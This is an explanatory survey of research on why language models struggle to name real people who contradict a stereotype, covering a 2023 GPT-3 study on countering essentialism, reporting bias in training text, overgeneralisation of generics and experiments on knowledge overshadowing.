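# Why language models struggle to name people who do not fit a stereotype

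## What a request for a counterexample demands

People sometimes ask language models to name a person who contradicts a common belief about a group, and the answers can be badly wrong. *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* (Allaway, Taneja and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to name individual Ethiopians in reply to the prejudiced claim "Ethiopian people are dirty". The model produced "kenyan marathon runners, michael jackson, and ryan reynolds". None of these are Ethiopian, since Kenya is a neighbouring country, Jackson was American and Reynolds is Canadian.

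The claim about Ethiopians is a stereotype, a belief that members of a social group share a trait. People often voice stereotypes as generics, which are generalisations with no stated quantity. For example, "Scots are drunkards" leaves open whether the speaker means all Scots, most of them or a few. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* that this range is wide. English speakers accept both "insects have six legs", which is true of almost all insects, and "mosquitoes carry malaria", which is true of fewer than 1% of mosquitoes. About a fifth of the generics they collected from real writing fitted "some" better than "most" or "all", judging by the probabilities that language models assigned.

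A counterexample is a member of the group who lacks the stereotyped trait. Generics such as "birds can fly" allow exceptions, and people who say this usually know about penguins. A counterexample therefore disproves a stereotype only if the stereotype is taken to mean that every member has the trait. Counterexamples are one kind of counter-stereotype, which is any statement that challenges a stereotype. Some others, such as "Lots of people are drunkards", don't name anyone.

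A non-prototypical individual is a person who belongs to a category but lacks the features usually associated with it, such as a male nurse. The idea comes from the psychology of categories. In 1975 Eleanor Rosch published a study in which 209 English speakers rated how good an example of its category each item was. They rated robins as more typical birds than penguins. The statistics of text reflect some of this ordering. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) measured the probability that language models assigned to a category name after an item, such as "bird" after "a robin is a" or "a penguin is a", for 565 items in ten categories. The correlations with Rosch's ratings ran from 0.24 to 0.41, and the models separated typical from atypical members less sharply than people did. The models were small by present standards, so these figures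 are a poor guide to what current models have learned.

### How a model produces a name

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training process then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After billions of passages, the model has a detailed record of which words tend to follow which others. When a user types a request, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

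A name comes out piece by piece in the same way. If its tokens are t₁ to tₙ, then

p(name | request) = p(t₁ | request) × p(t₂ | request, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | request, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token in a name depends on the request and on the part of the name already written. After "Michael", the token "Jackson" is likely on almost any subject, because the two words appear together so often in the training text. The calculation has no step for looking up the name in a register of people or checking whether the finished name meets the conditions in the request. Developers can add such a check, for example by connecting the model to a search engine.

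Companies also tune their models after this first training. Typically, people compare answers to the same request, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Tuning helps a model follow an instruction such as "name someone who does not fit", but its side effects on the model's other output are hard to trace. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues worked with raw probabilities partly because training a model as an assistant may skew its underlying distribution of language. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of how models treat politicians, countries and companies, reports only slightly less bias in instruction-tuned models than in untuned ones, with a gap of under a tenth of a standard deviation.

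### The tests an answer must pass

A correct counterexample has to pass four tests, and each can fail while the others hold.

A person named as a counterexample must exist. The researchers in the Ethiopian case prompted GPT-3 with a list of men to imitate that included Sherlock Holmes. Holmes would be a wrong answer to a request for a real man, but most readers would notice the mistake. A plausible name with an invented career is harder to catch. This kind of error is called a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact.

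The person must also belong to the group. Michael Jackson, for example, cannot be a counterexample to a stereotype about Ethiopians because he was not Ethiopian. Nationality is fairly easy to check. Religion and sexuality are harder because there may be no public record of them, and guessing may be intrusive.

The person must also lack the stereotyped trait. Florence Nightingale existed and was a nurse, but she is not a counterexample to the stereotype that nurses are women, because she was a woman. Gender is usually easy to judge, but many prejudices concern traits on which people will never agree. The system that Allaway and colleagues built offered Taylor Swift, Sarah Palin and Scarlett Johansson as women who are not vain, and the researchers noted that people may judge such answers differently. For a trait like vanity, there may be no correct answer to score against.

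Relevance is the least obvious requirement. Allaway and colleagues use Scottish babies as an example of a subgroup that does not fit the stereotype of Scots as drunkards. But babies of other nationalities aren't drunkards either, so a named Scottish infant would meet the other requirements and still tell a prejudiced listener nothing about Scots. *Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on generics, addresses a similar problem with birds. "Penguins can't fly long distances" is true but uninformative as an exception to "birds can fly", because it leaves open that penguins fly short distances. The paper's system therefore had separate filters for truth and relevance.

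A single error rate combines all these failures, but answering with an invented Ethiopian is wrong for a different reason than answering with a real Canadian, and the two errors probably need different fixes.

### Naming, inventing and understanding

Naming a real person who defies a stereotype is a different task from inventing a character who does. To write a short story about a male nurse, a model only has to keep to the description, without recalling facts about any real person. Models can fail even at this. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) lists continuations of a story that opens "At the altar, the nurse and his partner". The pronoun makes the nurse a man, but in nine of the sampled continuations the nurse came across as a woman. In one of them, the groom is a former appendicitis patient and the bride is the nurse who looked after him. The sample numbers run past 500, so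 these lapses look rare, but weak recall of real people cannot explain them.

Understanding a text about an atypical person is a different task from naming one, because the text supplies the name and the facts. A model may answer every question about an article on a male midwife and still be unable to name him when a user asks for a male midwife. The probabilities a model assigns are also an unreliable guide to what it can understand. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared sentences about ordinary events, such as a doctor discovering a cure, with sentences about unusual events and about impossible ones, such as a medication or a stamp discovering it. The models' probabilities did not reliably separate the impossible events from the unusual ones. A low probability for "the nurse adjusted his tie" is therefore weak evidence that the model treats male nurses as impossible.

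Results from one of these tasks can't be assumed to hold for another without an argument for why they should. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from naming, which requires the model both to satisfy the description and to recall a fact about the world.

### Three candidate explanations

One possible explanation is that words for a group and a trait raise the probability of the names that usually appear with them, perhaps enough to outweigh the request for an exception. This would be a case of knowledge overshadowing, in which one condition of a request dominates and the model ignores another. If this is right, the model may well have the necessary facts, and would then answer correctly when asked directly about the person it failed to name.

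Weak recall could produce the same wrong answers with no stereotype involved. A model learns about people from mentions in its training text, so it learns little about someone mentioned only a few times. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) cites earlier findings that language models amplify knowledge about names already prominent in that text. If weak recall is the cause, a model should do just as badly with obscure people who fit the stereotype.

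The failure may also come mainly or entirely from causes outside the model. Few such people may exist, or many may exist but hardly anyone has written about them. The base rate, the real share of a population with a given attribute, limits how many correct answers exist, and written coverage limits how many of them a model could have learned.

Biology professors in the United States show how the two limits combine. WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026) gives figures from a census of 2,104 women and 3,721 men at research universities in 2024. Women made up 46.94% of assistant professors but only 30.09% of full professors. Of the women, 9.36% had a Wikipedia biography, against 7.47% of the men. Women were therefore more likely to have a biography, but most of the biographies were of men (roughly 278, against 197 of women). The more than 1,900 women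 without one will be named on university pages and scientific papers, but whether a model can name them depends on how much it recalls from such scattered mentions.

### What people leave out of writing

People systematically write about some things more than others. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme used the term reporting bias for the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". They attributed the gap to writers leaving out what readers can infer and preferring what readers will find interesting. For example, writers are more likely to mention a pencil's color if it is blue than if it is yellow.

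Models trained on such text inherit the distortion to varying degrees. Shwartz and Choi found that models from 2018 and 2019 had picked up many facts too trivial for people to state, but overestimated how often rare, newsworthy events such as dying occur, sometimes beyond their frequency in the text. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome certain kinds of reporting bias. But *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that work with images and captions, found that more data and bigger models did not by default bring skills such as counting, which captions rarely exercise. Captions collected specifically to include the missing information did help. Both studies concern objects and scenes,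 so they leave open how far scale helps with people.

Writers tend to mention an object's color when it is unusual, as with a blue banana. If they described people the same way, they would write "female carpenter" for a woman and plain "carpenter" for a man, and counterexamples would be easier to find because the unusual attribute would sit next to the job. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, tested this with 37 occupation nouns in Wikipedia and in a Reddit collection of about 119 billion words. An occupation's gender imbalance correlated only very weakly with how often writers put a gender word in front of it (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia). On Reddit, the use of gender words correlated more strongly with the share of women in the job (0.49), and writers used both "male" and "female" more often for jobs with more women. The count covers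 only adjectives attached to the noun, so it misses gender shown by a pronoun or first name. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that writers flag atypical people as reliably as they flag blue bananas.

Reporting bias can also hide counterexamples. Gordon and Van Durme observed that even unusual facts go unmentioned when they are trivial. A more serious problem here is that writers seldom record the absence of a trait. A biography of a Scottish chemist will not normally mention that she is not a drunkard, although that is what makes her a counterexample. A biography of a male nurse, however, would probably mention his job, which is what makes him one. Requests that look alike may therefore differ considerably in how much text supports an answer.

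Some people never get a biography at all. Gordon and Van Durme recall that Cyc, a large hand-built database of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it contained from before then was. Wikipedia is also selective. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016) found that 15.5% of the biographies in its English edition were about women. The gap between men and women was wider among people known in only a few language editions than among worldwide celebrities, and the women included were on average slightly more notable than the men. That pattern would follow if women had to be more notable than men to be included, though the researchers could not tell whether Wikipedia's editors set this higher standard or adopted it from other media.

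Wikipedia's coverage of women has since grown, at least in places. Women reached 20% of English Wikipedia's biographies in December 2024 (Smith, *Celebrating a Milestone*). Among the American biology professors, women were less likely than men to have a biography until 2018, but 25% more likely by 2024. Bayer and Czarking0 (2026), in *Women in blue?*, connect this reversal with volunteer campaigns to write about women. Editors in one such campaign, Women in Red, created 78 of the 163 women's biographies added since 2015. A model trained on the Wikipedia of 2016 would thus have had a noticeably different set of women scientists to draw on than one trained on the Wikipedia of 2024, even if the profession itself had changed much less.

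## The 2023 study that raised the problem

The suggestion that stereotypes make atypical people hard to name comes from one paragraph near the end of a paper by Allaway and colleagues on essentialism, the belief that members of a group are fundamentally alike. Their main question was which replies to a prejudiced remark people find most convincing, and they built a system that wrote five kinds of reply automatically. One kind named individuals who lack the stereotyped trait, and these replies were often wrong. The system used davinci, a version of GPT-3 that continued whatever text it received and had not been tuned as an assistant. Allaway lists the paper under a 2022 workshop, and the team posted it online on 28 March 2023.

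### How the system wrote a reply

The researchers started from Social Bias Frames, a collection of offensive posts for which annotators had written out the stereotype behind each post. They kept a post only if at least two of its three annotators had written the same stereotype word for word. This left 227 post-stereotype pairs, spread unevenly over 25 groups. More than half were about Black people (66) or women (60). Three were about Ethiopians, and eight groups had one pair each.

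The system used only the stereotype and not the post. It split the stereotype into a group, a relation and a quality, so "Scots are drunkards" becomes "Scots", "are" and "drunkards". Every reply began by calling the stereotype a generalisation about the group, then continued in one of five ways.

| Kind of reply | Continuation for "Scots are drunkards" |
|---|---|
| Named individuals | Scots who are not drunkards, such as Ewan McGregor |
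| Subgroups | Scots who are not drunkards, such as Scottish babies |
| Another group | Americans can also be drunkards |
| People in general | Lots of people can be drunkards |
| Tolerance | All groups of people deserve tolerance |

Only the first two kinds need much knowledge of the world, and GPT-3 supplied it. For named individuals, the researchers gave GPT-3 a list of five men and had it continue with a similar list for the target group. They kept five completions and removed any entry identical to the group's name. The system then turned each remaining entry into a sentence stating that the person lacks the stereotyped quality. A discriminator, a smaller model trained on labelled examples to tell good sentences from bad ones, estimated how likely each sentence was to be true and relevant. The system put the three highest-ranked names, even if all the candidates were poor, into a template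 that began "The following ethiopian people are not dirty", or the equivalent for another stereotype.

### The parts borrowed from research on birds

Both the pattern for exceptions and the discriminator came from *Penguins Don't Fly*, in which Allaway and colleagues generated exceptions to 653 generics about everyday things. They treated a generic such as "birds can fly" as a rule:

K(x) ∧ P(y) ⇒ r(x, y)

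Here K is the kind (birds), P is the property (flying) and r is the relation between them (can). If x is a bird and y is flying, then x can do y. An exception meets the conditions of the rule but breaks its conclusion:

K(x) ∧ P(y) ∧ ¬r(x, y)

A penguin is a counterexample because it is a bird and cannot fly. An aeroplane with no engine cannot fly either, but it fails K(x), the part of the definition that requires a counterexample to belong to the group. The bird system drew its kinds of bird from GPT-3 and from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, while the 2023 system took its people from GPT-3 alone.

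The discriminator was fairly weak even on the kind of sentence it was trained to classify. The researchers trained it on sentences that crowdworkers had labelled as true or not, drawn from a set of 7,665 sentences about 150 generics. It was right on 75.2% of the sentences held back for testing, about half of which were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The researchers had deliberately left out generics about people, including nationalities and professions, to avoid producing stereotypes. The 2023 study then used the discriminator on claims about Ethiopians, Muslims and women, and reported no separate accuracy for them.

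Exceptions were also harder to produce than ordinary examples in the bird study, where 40% of the system's exceptions were true, compared with 71% of the examples that fitted the generic. After the outputs were filtered and ranked, annotators accepted 63% of the top-ranked exceptions and 91% of the top-ranked fitting examples. No prejudice about people was involved, so absorbed social stereotypes cannot be the only reason exceptions come out worse.

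### What was wrong with the printed replies

The 2023 paper contains four worked examples, two of which the researchers chose to illustrate factual errors. In the Ethiopian example, none of the three answers is Ethiopian, and one of them, "kenyan marathon runners", isn't an individual either. Placing these answers after "The following ethiopian people" also amounts to a false claim about their nationality. The reply that listed subgroups had the same fault, since most male athletes, female movie stars and people who practise Judaism are not Ethiopian.

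The system made a different kind of error about Muslims. For "Muslims are terrorists", it named "adult muslim men, all muslims, and malala yousafzai". Yousafzai, the Pakistani campaigner for girls' education, passes all four tests. The other two entries refer to Muslims but don't name individuals. "All muslims" also implies that no Muslims are terrorists, which is false because a few are. That entry probably passed the filter against repeating the group's name because it adds the word "all".

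None of the printed replies names an invented person. Their errors are naming people who don't belong to the requested category and confusing individuals with groups, so the replies are poor evidence about hallucinated people.

### What the prompt asked for

The researchers printed their prompts in an appendix. The prompt for individuals opens with "Consider the following groups of men" and lists Barack Obama, Sherlock Holmes, Usain Bolt, Ryan Reynolds and Stephen Hawking. It then repeats the opening with the target group in place of "men" for GPT-3 to continue. It includes no stereotype and no request for an exception, such as someone clean, sober or peaceful, so GPT-3 had the same task for every stereotype about women. The system added the trait only afterwards, when it built sentences for the discriminator to rank.

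GPT-3 proposed people who were not Ethiopian when it only had to continue a list of Ethiopians. The prompt did not ask for atypical people, so a difficulty with atypical people cannot easily explain these errors. This is an inference, since the researchers did not analyse the errors in this way.

Several errors may have simpler causes in the prompt. It used the word "groups" even where the researchers wanted individuals, which may be why "kenyan marathon runners" and "all muslims" turned up among the names. Some answers also seem to be copied from the prompt. Ryan Reynolds appears in both the prompt and the reply about Ethiopians. The prompt for subgroups misspells "athletes" as "atheletes", as do the replies about women and Ethiopians.

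Copying may have produced correct answers too. For the stereotype that Black people don't work, the system named Barack Obama, Misty Copeland (a ballet dancer) and Usain Bolt. All three are good answers, but two were in the prompt, so the reply is weak evidence of how well GPT-3 could recall Black people with jobs.

The ranking stage could have let through people outside the group, or even favoured them. In the bird study, exceptions had the form "penguins can't fly", which doesn't mention that penguins are birds. If the sentences about people had the same form, the discriminator scored something like "Ryan Reynolds is not dirty". His being Canadian doesn't make that sentence less plausible. Stereotyping could also have affected the scores, because the discriminator was built on a language model and might have rated the same sentence lower for someone with an Ethiopian name. Checking either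 possibility would require the full list of candidates with their scores, and the paper shows only the ones that were selected.

### The explanation the researchers offered

Allaway and colleagues noted that language models often pick up biases and stereotypes from their training text. For that reason, they wrote, models "may have difficulty producing *relevant* individuals who are not prototypical". This was one suggestion in a discussion of open problems. They cited earlier work on bias in generated text but did not test the suggestion themselves.

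Testing the stereotype explanation would require a comparison with equally obscure people who do fit the stereotype. It would also require simply asking for members of the group to see whether the model can name any. The study's prompt was close to that simple request, and the system's failure with Ethiopians fits weak recall or copying better than it fits the stereotype. However, three names are very little evidence, and the researchers picked the example because it was bad.

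Two years later, in the same line of research, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) asked a language model for exceptions directly. In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, they gave a later version of GPT-3 prompts such as "Generally, birds can fly. However, some birds cannot fly. These include:". They then used a newer model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to remove false answers. Annotators judged 94% of the resulting exceptions of this kind valid, compared with 21% from the system in *Penguins Don't Fly*. The generating model, the prompt and the filter all changed at once, so the comparison shows that language models can do better than the earlier system did, but not how much the direct request contributed.

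Many of the exceptions in the same article were things in a temporary condition, such as birds with a broken wing or chapels closed for renovation. About 63% of the ten highest-ranked exceptions to each generic about animals were of this type. A model can work out that a bird with a broken wing won't fly without knowing about any particular species. The equivalent for people would be "Scots who have given up alcohol", which is a sound exception to the stereotype but doesn't name anyone. Better performance on exceptions in general may therefore not carry over to naming people. The comparison with the earlier system also left out generics about people.

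### How people judged the replies

Allaway and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare the five kinds of reply. The workers acted as content moderators. They saw the original post, the stereotype or both, followed by the five replies. They could mark any reply as incorrect or ungrammatical, and then chose the most convincing one and a runner-up. Three people judged each of the 227 pairs under each of the three conditions. The researchers discarded 12 judgements that failed an attention check, leaving 2,031.

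"Lots of people" replies were the most popular first and second choice. The next most popular first choice was a plain appeal to tolerance, although it does not address the stereotype in question. The next most popular second choice was a reply about another group. The two kinds of direct counterexample were consistently the least popular. Workers who agreed with the prejudiced statement chose counterexamples even less often than other workers did.

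The researchers suspected that factual errors had hurt the counterexamples. Workers marked a high share of them as incorrect, compared with only 7% of the replies about another group. But the order of popularity stayed the same when the researchers excluded the statements that workers had marked as incorrect, so the errors workers noticed cannot fully explain why the counterexamples did badly.

This check could miss errors. A worker who didn't know that a named person was outside the group would have left the error unmarked, so some of the remaining statements may have been wrong. They may also have included true but weak answers, such as a list of famous people who have jobs. The researchers said that the role of correct individuals needed further study. They also chose not to run statistical tests, because they meant to explore a range of strategies rather than identify the best one.

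The share marked incorrect is an imperfect measure of GPT-3's accuracy. It combines factual errors with bad grammar, and it doesn't distinguish between naming someone outside the group and naming someone who has the stereotyped trait. It also varied between the three conditions even though the replies were identical, so part of the variation came from the workers. Most of the workers were white or male, unlike most of the stereotyped groups. Their reports of which reply they found convincing also don't measure whether a reply changes a prejudiced person's mind.

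### Traits on which people disagree

The researchers suggested that counterexamples may also have been unpopular because many stereotypes concern subjective traits. The claim that Black people don't work is easy to answer with a name, because a job is a matter of record. The stereotype that women are sex objects is hardly a factual claim. The system answered it with Ellen DeGeneres, Sarah Palin and Rachel Maddow, but no fact about Palin's life could show whether she is a valid counterexample. Listing three women as exceptions can also suggest that the stereotype is true of other women.

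A discriminator trained to predict how crowdworkers label statements about birds and household objects also assigns a probability to "Sarah Palin is not vain." That probability may reflect how often writers use similar words about Palin, or how closely the sentence resembles others that people labelled as true, so it would be a mistake to read it as an estimate of a fact.

People disagree about exceptions even when the subject is not a personal trait. In *Penguins Don't Fly*, Allaway and colleagues measured agreement on whether generated sentences were true and specific enough. Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. In the 2024 article, Allaway and colleagues asked annotators whether statements generated from generics about animals were generally true or generally false, and kappa was 0.44. People would very likely agree less about who is vain,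 though the 2023 study did not report a figure.

Some of any error rate for subjective traits will come from disagreement among the judges. A study of whether models can name atypical people would therefore do better with a less subjective trait, such as occupation.

### Whether models read generics as "all"

If language models read "Scots are drunkards" as a claim about every Scot, the stereotype might stop them from naming exceptions they know about. People make a similar mistake, known as generic overgeneralisation. They accept "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time, although male ducks don't lay eggs. Even people who have just said that male ducks don't lay eggs accept the statement on almost 20% of trials.

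Allaway and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 for the same error. They gave each model 10,488 generics about animals, each with a blank at the front, and asked for the five best words to fill it. They counted "all" or "every" among the five as overgeneralisation. The rate ranged from under 10% to over 90% of the generics, depending on the model. Adding an exception, such as "However, penguins cannot fly", lowered the rate substantially for GPT-4 but raised it for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2. The criterion is loose, because it counts "all" even when a model lists it after several better choices.

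A second test used 1,000 generics and asked about the universal claim and the exception in separate yes-or-no questions. The GPT models tested rejected the universal claim and accepted the exception in about 71% of cases. Only about 2% of cases could be explained by a model lacking information about the exception. In the remaining cases of overgeneralisation, the models accepted both a universal claim, such as "all birds can fly", and its exception, that penguins cannot. A model can therefore overgeneralise even when it has information about the exceptions, so overgeneralising does not by itself explain a failure to produce one.

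The researchers also tested inference with made-up animals. Given that sheep have horns and that a Yeb is a sheep, the three GPT models treated "a Yeb has horns" as a logical consequence about 95% of the time, although it doesn't follow, since some sheep have no horns. When the prompt also mentioned sheep whose horns had been removed, the rate fell to 27% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 36% for GPT-3, but only to 85% for GPT-4. The first two models seem to have treated one exception as a reason to doubt the rule for an unrelated sheep.

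Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found the confusion in a wider set of 28 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked whether "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". The models wrongly said yes to questions of this form about 75% of the time, almost exactly as often as they said yes when the premise was "All cats are cute". Some models may have been inclined to say yes to anything. But when a prompt stated that a particular individual was an exception, the models respected this about 87% of the time.

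These tests used few or no stereotypes about people. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues tested 504 stereotyping sentences. They added "all", "most" or "some" to each sentence, or left it unchanged, and recorded which version made the trait most probable to Mistral 7B, a small open model. "All" fitted negative stereotypes best, while "most" fitted positive ones best. When the wording changed from "Catalans" to "people who are Catalan", "some" became the best fit for negative stereotypes about real groups. Tuning the model as an assistant also moved its readings of real stereotypes from "all" towards "some".

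The tuned model still favoured "all" in many cases when the group was invented, as in "craguils are murderers", even in the "people who are" form. It could not have learned a stereotype of craguils from its training text, so this tendency must come from something more general, perhaps the way people write about murderers and other dangerous kinds of people. If the same tendency affects requests for names, its strength would depend on the trait as well as the group.

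The latest evidence makes that less certain. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked twelve models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, to rate how acceptable generics are. The 2023 study relied on a theory that people accept a generic on little evidence when the trait is dangerous or otherwise striking. The models recognised which traits were striking but did not treat this as a reason to accept the generic. Their ratings depended mainly on whether they judged the statement to be true, and in some models also on whether it claimed too much. The two results may be compatible, because the newer study asked models direct questions while the 2023 study measured the probabilities of words. The newer study also did not test generics about social groups, so it does not show how current models treat a dangerous trait when the sentence is about people.

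## How a common association overrides part of the request

The prompt in the 2023 study set only one condition, so it couldn't show whether a familiar association can override a second condition. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested requests with two conditions, such as "female AI scientists". They found answers that met one condition but not the other, and called this knowledge overshadowing.

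The definition concerns the model's probabilities. Let D be the dominant condition and N the neglected one. Overshadowing occurs when

p(answer | D, N) ≈ p(answer | D)

In the example, D is "AI scientists" and N is "female". If the model neglects N, deleting "female" barely changes the probability of each name. The 2024 paper calls the two conditions A and B, but uses A for the neglected condition in its table of examples and for the dominant one in its formula.

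A model asked for outstanding female AI scientists can neglect the word "female" and list Yoshua Bengio. The resulting false statement combines two true ones, that Bengio is an outstanding AI scientist and that Fei-Fei Li is an outstanding female AI scientist.

### What OLMo-7B answered

Most companies keep their training text secret, so outsiders can't check how often a given combination appears in it. But OLMo-7B's developers published both the model and its training text, a collection called Dolma. Zhang and colleagues gave OLMo-7B requests and counted how often the requested combination and its more common counterpart appeared in Dolma.

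| Request | Errors in the answer | Mentions: common counterpart to requested combination |
|---|---|---|
| Female AI scientists | Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio (men), Emine Saner (a journalist) | 431 to 0 |
| Male nurses | Stephen Reisinger (a footballer), Danielle Haddad (a woman) | 112,177 to 5,124 |
| Black scientists | George Smith and Linton Wells II (white), Daniel Chee Tsui (Asian), Dorothy J. Hart (an actress) | 120,650 to 15,204 |
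| Homosexual marriages | Barack and Michelle Obama | 15,446 to 4,045 |
| Someone who was not a theoretical physicist known for relativity | Albert Einstein | 11,365 to 7,265 |

The researchers concluded that the model kept the occupation and ignored the gender or race. That describes the errors with LeCun and Bengio, but not every error. Saner is a woman who does not work in AI, and Reisinger is a man who is not a nurse. Within a single answer, the model sometimes ignored the gender and sometimes the occupation.

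The mention counts are rough. The count for female AI scientists is zero, but Dolma must contain something about them, because OLMo-7B correctly named Fei-Fei Li in the same answer. The count probably covers only certain phrasings. The 2024 table also labels men as the more common group among nurses, which looks like a mistake, and a later version reverses the label.

The ratios range from about 22 to 1 for nurses to about 1.6 to 1 for the question about Einstein. OLMo-7B made mistakes on all five probes, so they can't show that a higher ratio causes more errors. The paper gives no error rate for these probes and no matching results for easier requests, such as female nurses.

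One mistake in OLMo-7B's answer about marriages is a failure to recall a name correctly. The model listed David Burtka with a "Neil Patrick Gaskarth", but Burtka's husband is the actor Neil Patrick Harris. The real couple meets both conditions, so overshadowing does not explain the mistake.

### How a weakened condition changes the winner

An invented example shows how little a condition has to weaken before the wrong name wins. Suppose that a model scores each candidate like this:

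score = p(name | field) × p(female | name)^w

The first factor is the probability of the name given the field, and the second is the probability that the person is female. The exponent w sets how much weight the condition gets. The condition counts in full at w = 1, as the ordinary rules of probability require, and has no effect at w = 0, which is complete overshadowing.

A famous man has a first factor of 0.20 and a second of 0.01. A lesser-known woman has 0.004 and 0.99.

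| Weight w | Famous man | Lesser-known woman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 |
| 0.85 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 0.5 | 0.0200 | 0.0040 |
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.0040 |

She wins when the condition that the person be female gets full weight, but he wins by a factor of five when it gets half weight. Lowering the weight barely changes her score, because 0.99 stays close to 1 at any of these weights, but it quickly raises his by shrinking the penalty for being a man. He is 50 times as likely as she is based on the field alone, and she is 99 times as likely as he is to be female, so they tie at the weight w where 99^w = 50, which is log 50 / log 99, or about 0.85. The model can therefore give the condition most of its proper weight and still name the man.

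Weak recall can produce the same result even at full weight (w = 1). If the training data contains so little about the woman that the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to her being female, her score falls to 0.0020, which ties with the man's, and she loses if she is also more obscure than in the example.

Real models do not calculate a score in two separate steps like this, but the example suggests why asking for several names is harder than asking for one. Once the model has named the best-known women, the remaining women have lower scores, while all the famous men are still available. In the paper's table, OLMo-7B's answer goes from Li to Saner and then to the two men. This fits the explanation, although a single list is weak evidence.

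### Training models on lopsided facts

To test whether imbalance causes the errors, Zhang and colleagues built imbalanced training sets. They started from CounterFact, a dataset of made-up statements such as "Jan Peerce performed jazz music at festivals", so that models could not have learned the answers beforehand. They turned these statements into questions about when an event happened, where it happened, what gender a person was, and who did or did not fit a description. In each training set, facts with one answer outnumbered facts with another by 10, 25, 50 or 100 to 1.

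They then fine-tuned five open models on these sets, which means they trained existing models further. The models had between 410 million and 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each model went through its data 40 times, and the researchers ran every experiment five times.

Their measure, the relative hallucination rate, compares how often the model gives the common answer when it is wrong with how often it gives it when it is right:

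relative rate = p(common answer | rare question) / p(common answer | common question)

For example, if a model gives the common answer to 80% of the common questions and to 60% of the rare ones, its relative rate is 75%. Dividing by the rate on common questions prevents a model from scoring well merely because it failed to learn the common facts.

| Relative hallucination rate (%) | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
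|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Mistral-7B | 50.6 | 55.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |
| Gender, Llama-2-7B | 57.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 | 68.2 |
| Negation, Mistral-7B | 73.6 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 88.3 |
| Negation, Llama-2-7B | 72.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

The rate rose with the imbalance for every model and subject. This is much better evidence than the OLMo-7B probes, because the researchers controlled the training data and varied the ratio.

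The gender figures come from a task in which the models read a description of what a person did and answered with a gender, not a name. Mistral-7B's 75.3% is therefore not the share of requests for a woman that it answered with a man. Going from a description to a name is probably harder, partly because of the reversal curse, in which a model that learned a fact with the name before the description fails to find the name from the description.

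The facts were also arbitrary, so the model could only memorise them. In a sample from the location task, five unrelated events all had the answer "Dubai" and a sixth had "Istanbul", and nothing in the descriptions pointed to either city. A model that memorised nothing and always answered "Dubai" would have a relative rate of 100%. Real requests usually contain more clues. For example, a biography of a male nurse will contain a man's name and many pronouns.

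### The log-linear law

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, looked for a formula that would predict the error rate. They trained models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which let them control exactly what each model had seen. They varied one of three quantities at a time:

- **Popularity** is the number of common facts divided by the number of rare ones.
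- **Length** is the number of tokens in the whole request divided by the number in the part that sets it apart.
- **Model size** is the number of parameters.

One model completed the sentence "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un, who matches the country but is a politician rather than a singer.

For each quantity v, the relative rate R followed

R = a × log(v / v₀)

where a and v₀ are constants fitted separately for each quantity. On this formula, every tenfold increase in v adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 10:1 to 100:1 therefore does as much damage as going from 100:1 to 1,000:1. The researchers fitted the formula to the synthetic data and used it to predict the rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by an average of 8% of the actual rate, or about four points when the rate was 50%.

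The formula can't hold at every scale, because a model can't give the common answer more than 100% of the time. Llama-2-7B reached a relative rate of 100% at a ratio of 100:1 on the 2024 paper's synthetic data. The gender results in that paper also fit the formula poorly. Mistral-7B's rate rose by 4.5 points between 10:1 and 25:1, then by 9.3 and 10.9 points over the next two doublings of the ratio. A straight line on a logarithmic scale would rise most in the first step, because the ratio grew 2.5-fold.

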